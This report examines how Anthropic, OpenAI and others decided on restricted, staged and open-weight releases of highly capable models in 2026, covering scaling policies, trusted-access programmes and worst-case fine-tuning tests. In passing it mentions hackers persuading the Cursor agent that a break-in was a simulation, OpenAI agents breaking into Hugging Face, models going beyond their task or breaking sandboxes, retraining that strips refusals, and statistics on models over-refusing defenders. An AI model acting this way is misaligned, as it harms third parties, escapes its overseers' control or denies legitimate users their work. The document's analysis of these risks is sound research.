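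Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve it. This puts the decision before people who are less involved in launching products. But the extra analysis and the extra approval have different triggers. If Anthropic relied partly on its rivals' behaviour and decided that this was not a major part of its case, the Board and the Trust would be told of the decision but would not have to approve it.

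The policy also has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
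| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

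The table leaves out the situation that probably matters most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because the first requires a clear lead and the second requires all its competitors to have strong safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, and it still plans to keep its level 3 protections.

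GovAI traced Anthropic's first clause of this kind to 2023, when the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The next version allowed this if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In both versions, Anthropic started from strict requirements and needed a reason to lower them. Since February 2026, it has started from weaker requirements, and it adds stronger ones if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them.

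That reversal matters most when the evidence is poor. Under the older arrangement, the stricter safeguards stayed in place if Anthropic couldn't tell what its rivals were doing. Now Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case, because both of its promises to delay require strong or clear evidence about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies.

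### What the Risk Reports have said about benefits

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued mainly for the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, and tried to count only what the company contributes beyond the rest of the industry. It said Anthropic can put extra effort into valuable uses such as medicine and education, and can develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy and for governments to require. It also said Anthropic can inform policymakers and the public about what its models do, more credibly than if it did not build them.

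Anthropic's examples included discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profits and a report that more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific databases and literature in the previous 28 days. It also listed research methods it had published and its support for California's law on frontier AI. Anthropic described these activities but did not estimate how much good each had done or how much of that good would have happened anyway.

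The determination takes up one short paragraph. Anthropic judged that the risks were low for each danger it prioritised, though it cautioned that the effects of speeding up AI development are hard to analyse. It concluded that its development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do good. It gave no figures for the benefit or the harm. Elsewhere in the report, it said that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages when choosing which dangers to prioritise, and at other times reasons informally.

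If the risks really were low, a short argument may have been enough, and Anthropic said its case might have to rely more on the benefits section if risks rose. But an argument about the whole company does little to help choose a level of availability. It would support a release to vetted users and a release to everyone about equally well, because both help to keep Anthropic at the frontier. To choose between them, the company would need to say what general access adds to both the benefit and the harm, as in the invented example.

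By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company still believed that it passed the cost-benefit test, according to a news item on the share-trading platform Webull.

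The August report defined the risk of misalignment as the total expected harm left after mitigation. Anthropic divided this into the probability of a problem, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm Anthropic's safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the formula was true but did not know how anyone could add up the harms or use the result. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) state its main conclusions in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Readers can use these words to rank dangers, but they can't subtract them from a benefit or check whether the two reports used the same scale. thezvi welcomed the decision to cover both absolute and marginal risk.

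According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, and the World Health Organization's Africa office cut the time needed to produce an Ebola situation report from up to a day to under an hour. Such figures are a better starting point than general claims about progress. To use the security figure in a release decision, Anthropic would also need to know how many of the flaws defenders would have found anyway, how many they fixed before an attacker could use them, and how many they could have found if the model had been available only to vetted users.

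### For and against competitor clauses

Anthropic's main argument for its clause is that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

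Honesty is another argument against promising to pause whatever rivals do, because a company that has made this promise may avoid admitting that its model has crossed a threshold. GovAI doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better to be open about the limits than to retain a promise the company would not follow. GovAI was also concerned about the older type of clause, because a company that wants to escape a pause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small "even when it wasn't". The newer policy only partly reduces that incentive, since Anthropic can still cite marginal risk to justify going ahead.

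One objection is that every company can believe it is the careful one. If Anthropic and OpenAI each continue because the other might be less careful, total risk can rise even if neither is reckless. A pause would show governments and competitors that a company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. GovAI doubted that a report that found the risk unacceptable but still justified deployment would have the same effect. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

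Anthropic's recommendations to the industry describe what would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. As thezvi pointed out, if Anthropic does less than it recommends, its measures are not enough by its own account. The clause may explain why the company proceeds, but it doesn't make proceeding safe. GovAI concluded that a company that believes the problem is collective should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

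The policy advocate Nathan Calvin made a related criticism in autumn 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he listed Anthropic's abandoned commitment to slow down or stop alongside its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made, including aggressive filtering of biology questions and the delay of Mythos. His examples are evidence that Anthropic has restrained itself despite competition. OpenAI likewise said in November that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases and that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither case shows that a company could keep restraining itself for years if a rival did not slow down.

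The risk of losing the lead to rivals is also a stronger argument against stopping development than against limiting a release. Anthropic decided to keep a system called Model 2 for internal use. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Anthropic could use those abilities in its research without offering them to customers. This approach has drawbacks, since internal use carries its own risks and Anthropic gave up whatever revenue Model 2 might have earned to help fund safety research and future models. But a company that cites its rivals to justify general access needs to explain why keeping the model in-house, or limiting it to vetted users, would weaken its position so much.

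## Releasing to some users first

A developer that isn't ready to sell a model to everyone can let some people use it. The developer can invite partners, accept applications from professionals, or sell a filtered version to the public and a less filtered one to people it has vetted. It can also begin with a small group and widen access in stages. Anthropic and OpenAI each combined several of these arrangements in 2026, mainly for models that were good at breaking into computers.

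| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What the developer checks | What it logs | What could end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners only | Organisations it invites, usually because many others depend on their software | Each partner's own security and its agreement to limits on use | Queries, and the results that partners report | Safeguards strong enough for a public version |
| Vetted professionals | Applicants who pass a review | Identity, employer, purpose and account security | Queries, linked to a known person or organisation | Filters that can tell defenders from attackers |
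| One model with two sets of safeguards | Everyone for the filtered version, vetted users for the other | Every request to the filtered version, every applicant for the other | Queries to both, and what the filters block | Filters so precise that few people need an exemption |
| Gradual widening | A small group, then larger ones | How the last group used the model | Misuse, false alarms and mistakes at each stage | A date, a test result or the developer's own judgement |

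A developer has to change its controls as it gives more organisations access. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance per year (an invented figure) of having a login stolen, and that the thefts are independent. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. With 200 it is about 63%, and with 2,000 the developer should expect about ten thefts a year. A developer can rely largely on having chosen its partners well when it has 50 of them, but with thousands of approved users it has to assume that some accounts have been stolen, so logging and fast suspension matter more than the original check.

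### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview only to partners. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave access to organisations that maintain important software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) named eleven outside partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic later said it had about 50 initial partners.

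Anthropic gave the model to defenders first because the model was skilled at finding unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and writing working attacks on them. The company argued that general access could help attackers as much as defenders. Before wide internal use began on 24 February, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether an early version might damage the company's systems, which it had not done with any earlier model.

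Anthropic confirmed in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that mattered most for this release. Anthropic judged catastrophic risk low for the dangers the policy does cover, and it thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The company therefore showed that it would hold back a model when its policy didn't require it to. But nobody could have predicted from the policy who would get access or when Anthropic would admit more users.

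In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that it would make the models generally available once it had built those safeguards. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it repeated that it had not built them. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. It estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

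Later that month, Anthropic released a filtered model of the same class to the public. Anthropic had not said how well the safeguards needed to perform, so readers of the two posts could not check whether it had met its own condition.

The partners also had to keep their findings confidential at first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic dropped the confidentiality terms about a month after the launch and let partners publish what they had found. Secrecy makes sense for an unpatched flaw, since publishing it would help attackers. But a rule covering all findings would have kept other defenders from learning which methods worked, and would have left Anthropic as the main source on how well its own programme was going.

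### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

The public model, Claude Fable 5, shared a base model with Claude Mythos 5 but had different safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic put Fable on general sale with conservative filters and limited Mythos, which lacked those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, to a small group of partners. It kept this split for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on 9 November.

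Fable 5.2 blocks requests for exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks to find a system's weaknesses) and most biology research. When a filter flags a request, an older model answers it instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The switch is automatic in most Claude applications, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that customers who use the programming interface must set it up themselves.

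The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, because a programmer with a harmless question gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks doesn't prove this on its own, since a more lenient filter would also block less.

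Access to Mythos also widened. Anthropic picked the first partners itself, but by November any security team could apply to its Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists could apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The unfiltered version could be useful to biologists. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, and that the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 shells.

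Giving defenders a head start is a weaker strategy in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user within weeks. Scientists can't protect people against a new pathogen that quickly, so a few months of early access would leave the public about as exposed as before. The case for giving vetted biologists unfiltered access is that they can do useful research while the filters stay in place for everyone else, perhaps permanently.

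Any company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 without going through either programme, by using Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Here Anthropic restricts the task instead of the user. This gives less protection if customers can scan someone else's code.

Mythos 5.2, the unfiltered model, isn't far ahead of Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone. In a test with 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off rediscovered 81.3%. The two performed roughly equally on Anthropic's other cybersecurity tests, according to Mediasat. Vetted users therefore benefit mostly from the lack of filters, and Anthropic can also relax the filters on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 for them.

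Anthropic made a temporary exception to its 30-day data retention for some customers in the Cyber Verification Program. Customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data could keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until the company's new monitoring system was ready for them. These customers have passed a check, but the exception means Anthropic has no records of their use of the version with the fewest filters, where an investigator would most need them if someone stole a login.

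### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI started with vetted professionals when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and it later added access tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

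Evidence suggested that ordinary safeguards served defenders badly. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 exchanges between AI models and students defending live systems in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening (closing off ways into a system). They never refused requests to analyse logs. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a prompt if it contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the student explained that the work was defensive.

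There was some reason to distrust the explanation given to the models. In August, according to Mediasat, hackers told the programming agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies. Checking who holds the account gives the developer information that it can't get from the prompt.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests on general models, but the models' own training to refuse remains. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, which also refuse less. OpenAI tested the difference with requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red,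 completed 95.0%.

Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the most offensive work. OpenAI intends it for tasks such as code review, malware analysis and incident response, which the test didn't measure. Under the later rules, Blue also has less effect on the strongest general models.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Nobody needs to | Individuals, companies and governments | Companies only, with rare exceptions |
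| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a further approval |

An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. A stolen password is of little use without the key. Companies may have to describe their security work and provide evidence that OpenAI can trust them. The extra abilities stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff or projects. Users of OpenAI's programming tools may also have to turn them on for a request. Customers may test only systems that they own or have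 permission to test, and may not resell access. Approval does not exempt them from data retention.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September and gave full use of the model's security abilities to a small group it called alpha testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration".

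The ordinary version followed quickly. On 3 September OpenAI began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work. On the day of release, it said it had also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk, so a user's record can tighten the safeguards as well as relax them.

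Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework applied to this release, because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards. It still left OpenAI to decide who would get which abilities. Although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold, both companies sold a filtered version to the public and gave vetted users a less restricted one.

Two months later OpenAI went further and released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that select Red customers got the model first and that all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks. OpenAI also added continuous monitoring and, for high-risk tools, accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. In a test that tempted the model to go beyond its task,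 it stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is good evidence that the model had become less likely to attack the wrong target by itself, but it doesn't show whether a dishonest customer could direct the model at one.

### Whether defenders used the head start

A head start protects people only if defenders find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before attackers have a similar model. The first step, finding flaws, went very well. By 22 May, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

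The clearest success was Firefox. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison wasn't controlled, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but it is some evidence that the restricted model added a lot to what defenders could already do with a public one.

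Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published how many serious flaws had reached each stage.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed them as real | 1,587 |
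| The checkers confirmed them as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Anthropic sent some flaws to maintainers unchecked when they asked for that, so the stages don't form a strict sequence. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it was probably missing some patches, but it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down.

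A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If that average counts only flaws already patched, it is too low, because it excludes the 455 still waiting, including any that will take longest. Companies fixing their own code were faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. A shortage of people to write and test fixes held back patching more than limited access to Mythos did, at least for open-source software.

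Anthropic later reported that defenders had found more than 33,000 serious flaws with Claude, but this too is a count of flaws found, not fixed. OpenAI's November figures have the same limitation. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying CyberScoop, says that the owners had patched everything. The Indian Express gives a more specific and more plausible account, in which Mozilla had only begun to release fixes and OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

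The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. An attacker with a comparable model and no safeguards could presumably do the same for a similar price, which is the best argument for letting defenders go first. The Firefox results also suggest that defenders need early access to each new generation of models, because it can reveal flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla had spent most of the year hardening the browser with successive Claude models, and each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found, according to a Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security.

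Anthropic's lead over its rivals was short. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had probably caught up by 7 August, four months after the launch of Glasswing, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. That level concerns well-defended systems, whereas AISI had shown only that Mythos Preview could take over weakly defended ones.

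Four months is barely enough under the security industry's usual timetable, which is to publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after it is patched if that comes sooner. If a partner found a flaw on the first day and patched it in two weeks, the details would come out after about two months. If a partner found one a month into the project and it stayed private for the full 90 days, it would become public on about day 120, just as OpenAI made its announcement, and users would still have to install the fix.

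Defenders had longer than this in practice because OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest abilities. The defenders' lead over attackers ends when somebody releases a comparable model without effective safeguards or when an attacker gains access to a restricted one. It doesn't end when another careful developer catches up, though each additional developer with such a model adds more accounts and weights to protect.

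### Who gets protected

Anthropic's choice of partners was also a choice about whose software to secure first. All eleven named launch partners were American, and several were among the richest companies in the world. OpenAI would not name Astra's alpha testers. A voter or a hospital that disagreed with either company's choice had no obvious way to challenge it.

Anthropic replies that fixing widely used software protects people who never touch the model. Repairing a flaw in a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs the update, so starting with the most widely used code is probably the fastest way to protect the most people. This works less well for a hospital whose weakness is in old equipment or custom software, which no launch partner would have examined.

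Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber abilities. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 partners, at most one in a thousand of those. Even a programme ten times larger would have left out almost all of them, so only a product on general sale, or tools built into other companies' products, could reach the rest.

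Both companies have moved in that direction, Anthropic with Claude Security and OpenAI with the *Daybreak Defense Network*. In OpenAI's network, security companies such as Check Point and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber models into products for their own customers, or test them in such products. A small business can benefit from one of these products without applying to OpenAI, if it can afford one.

Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because they can't apply for Daybreak Red as individuals and Blue completed only 2% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's August test. The Vanguard USA reported that some told TechCrunch Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were leaving the American models for open ones, some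 of them Chinese. If many do, OpenAI and Anthropic will have less to log and less chance of noticing misuse, and the researchers will have weaker tools.

Stricter checks on individuals are justified because, as OpenAI could argue, they are harder to vet than companies, which have a legal identity, security staff and more to lose. But this doesn't justify excluding individuals altogether, particularly as independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies miss. OpenAI has in effect conceded part of this point by allowing occasional exceptions, but nobody can apply for one.

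Defenders outside the United States depend on the US government as well as the companies for access. The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries, but when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after the government had suspended it, access went first to a set of American organisations. An electricity company abroad could therefore pass all of Anthropic's checks and still lose access to the model. Some foreign governments may prefer open weights for this reason, despite the weaker safeguards.

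Critics also suspect commercial motives. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical revenue stream. Telling customers that a model is too dangerous for the public is good advertising for the model, and a company that also sells defences against similar models gains when people fear them.

Several facts make it unlikely that the restrictions were only marketing. SoftwareReviews' *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* describes Glasswing as a $100 million initiative, and Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for about two months. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, so vetted users pay nothing extra for the missing filters. Under OpenAI's rules, buying a contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak. The companies still have an incentive to favour large customers among the applicants who qualify. Outsiders could check whether they do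 so if each company published how many applicants it accepts and rejects, by country and size.

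## Deciding whether to publish the weights

Anthropic and OpenAI can suspend a vetted user, tighten a filter or close a programme because they control access to the servers that run their models. A developer that publishes the weights gives up those options, so evidence that justified a hosted release may not justify an open one.

Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't claim that it would catch misuse or that it has chosen trustworthy users. It can still claim that users can't get dangerous help, but refusal training is weak support for that claim because users can train the model to stop refusing. The case for publishing therefore depends almost entirely on the model being unable to give dangerous help, even after a skilled person has modified it.

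A decision to publish is also permanent. In 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, published the weights of its model GLM-5.3. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face later recorded 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. The download count overstates the number of users, since one user's software can download a model many times. If Z.ai deleted the page, the copies already downloaded would remain.

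### What people gain from the weights

The relevant benefit of publishing the weights is only what it adds to a hosted release. For example, users who run a model locally don't have to send confidential material to anyone. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends Meta's small open model for analysing documents and other work where privacy matters. Larger models are harder to run. Meta's Muse Spark Open needs two high-end Apple desktop computers, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running open models at scale can take considerable computing power and expertise. The privacy benefit is therefore easiest to get from small models, which are usually also the least dangerous to publish.

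Publishing a model's weights lets other companies compete to host it, and open models can be cheaper to use than closed ones, though they aren't always. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a general index of ability at $0.68 per task, while the closed Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. But xAI's closed Grok 4.6 scored 61 at $0.84, the same price as the open Kimi K3, which scored 60.

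Publishing a model's weights lets researchers examine and alter it. OpenAI chose not to train the written reasoning of its gpt-oss models, published in 2025, to look acceptable, partly so that outsiders could study whether reading it helps to catch misbehaviour. Small companies can also build on an open model without depending on a rival's terms. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that a few companies should not control advanced AI.

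Hugging Face provides the best recent example of local defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company investigated with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that tools which stop one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). The example does show that a hosted model's safeguards can block a defender's requests in an emergency. However, a trusted-access programme that had already vetted Hugging Face might have met the same need without giving the model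 to attackers.

### The value of waiting

A developer can host a model now and publish it later, but it can't publish now and return to hosting alone. It can use the hosted period to learn whether the model is dangerous. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

- B is the extra benefit of an open release over a hosted one.
- b is the part of that benefit lost with each month of delay.
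- m is the number of months needed to learn whether the model is dangerous.
- p is the probability that it is.
- H is the harm that publishing causes if it is.

Measured against keeping the model hosted for good, the possible results are as follows.

| Choice | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | B | B − H |
| Wait, then publish only if it is safe | B − mb | 0 |

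If the model is dangerous, waiting avoids a net loss of H − B. If it is safe, waiting costs mb. Multiplying each by its probability, waiting is better when

p(H − B) > (1 − p)mb.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 60, b is 2, m is 6 and H is 1,000. If the probability of danger is 5%, waiting avoids an expected loss of 47 (0.05 × 940) and gives up an expected 11.4 (0.95 × 12), so the developer should wait. At 1%, the figures are 9.4 and 11.9, so it should publish. The two are equal at about 1.3%, so in this example a developer that is 98% sure its model is safe should still wait.

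The formula assumes that the hosted model itself causes no extra harm, that each month of delay loses the same amount of benefit, and that the developer will know the answer after m months. The last assumption is optimistic, but at a 5% probability of danger, waiting is still the better choice if the tests would catch a dangerous model about one time in four. The developer must also be willing to act on a bad result. If it will publish on a fixed date whatever the results, it loses the benefits of earlier release without avoiding the harm.

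H is lower if a comparable open model is already available, because attackers can download that instead. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway, H falls from 1,000 to 200. At a 5% probability of danger, waiting then avoids a loss of 7 but causes a loss of 11.4, so the developer should publish.

But users can download the other model too. If B and b also fall by 80%, to 12 and 0.4, waiting avoids a loss of 9.4 and causes one of 2.3, so the developer should wait after all. Reducing the harm and the benefits by the same proportion never changes which choice is better. A rival's open model strengthens the case for publishing only if it reduces the harm from publishing by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefits.

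### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledged that attackers could retrain the models, and that the company could not then add safeguards or withdraw access. Without such retraining, the larger model had not reached the High threshold in any area. OpenAI also wanted to know whether an attacker could bring it to High, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

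In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an adversary could make OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a skilled adversary who had good training systems and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to comply with dangerous requests, which reduced its refusals to almost none without making it less capable. They then used OpenAI's strongest training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the Preparedness Framework's High threshold in that area.

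The comparison models were OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below High, and three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for the retrained model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one, worse on the others |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About equal to o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
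| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below human experts |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | A slight gain within the margin of error, still below o3 |
| Simulated networks | Solved none without hints |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing it would increase the biological abilities of open models only slightly, if at all.

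The method was a clear improvement on the testing of earlier open models. Developers of those models often reported how frequently the published version refused dangerous requests, which is a poor measure of risk when users can remove the refusals. The comparisons with other open models were also cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those models and so probably underestimated their capabilities.

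Performing worse than o3 was only moderately reassuring, though, because o3 already outscored most virologists on questions in their own fields. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives the decision some support, but it could not rule out moderate uplift.

The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when their developers released them. It cited the two newer models as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical in small steps, and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

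Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, read a draft and unpublished details of the method and questioned OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting whose answers were not online. It declined to repeat every test with better software around the model because it expected little gain. OpenAI published the urgent recommendations it rejected and its reasons, so readers can judge them, but it still did most of the testing itself.

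A more general limit of worst-case tests is that they cover only the training methods their testers know, and training methods improve after a release. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains because gpt-oss had already had so much training, and their cybersecurity version did gain very little. A year later, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model it had used for GLM-5.2. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another developer with similar skill and resources could perhaps have made a comparable gain. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about gpt-oss, which was a weaker model.

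### Meta's open and closed models

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023 and used openness to distinguish itself from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta's 2025 framework rated risk for a particular form of release, so the company could decide differently for each model. In 2026 it kept its Muse Spark models closed at first.

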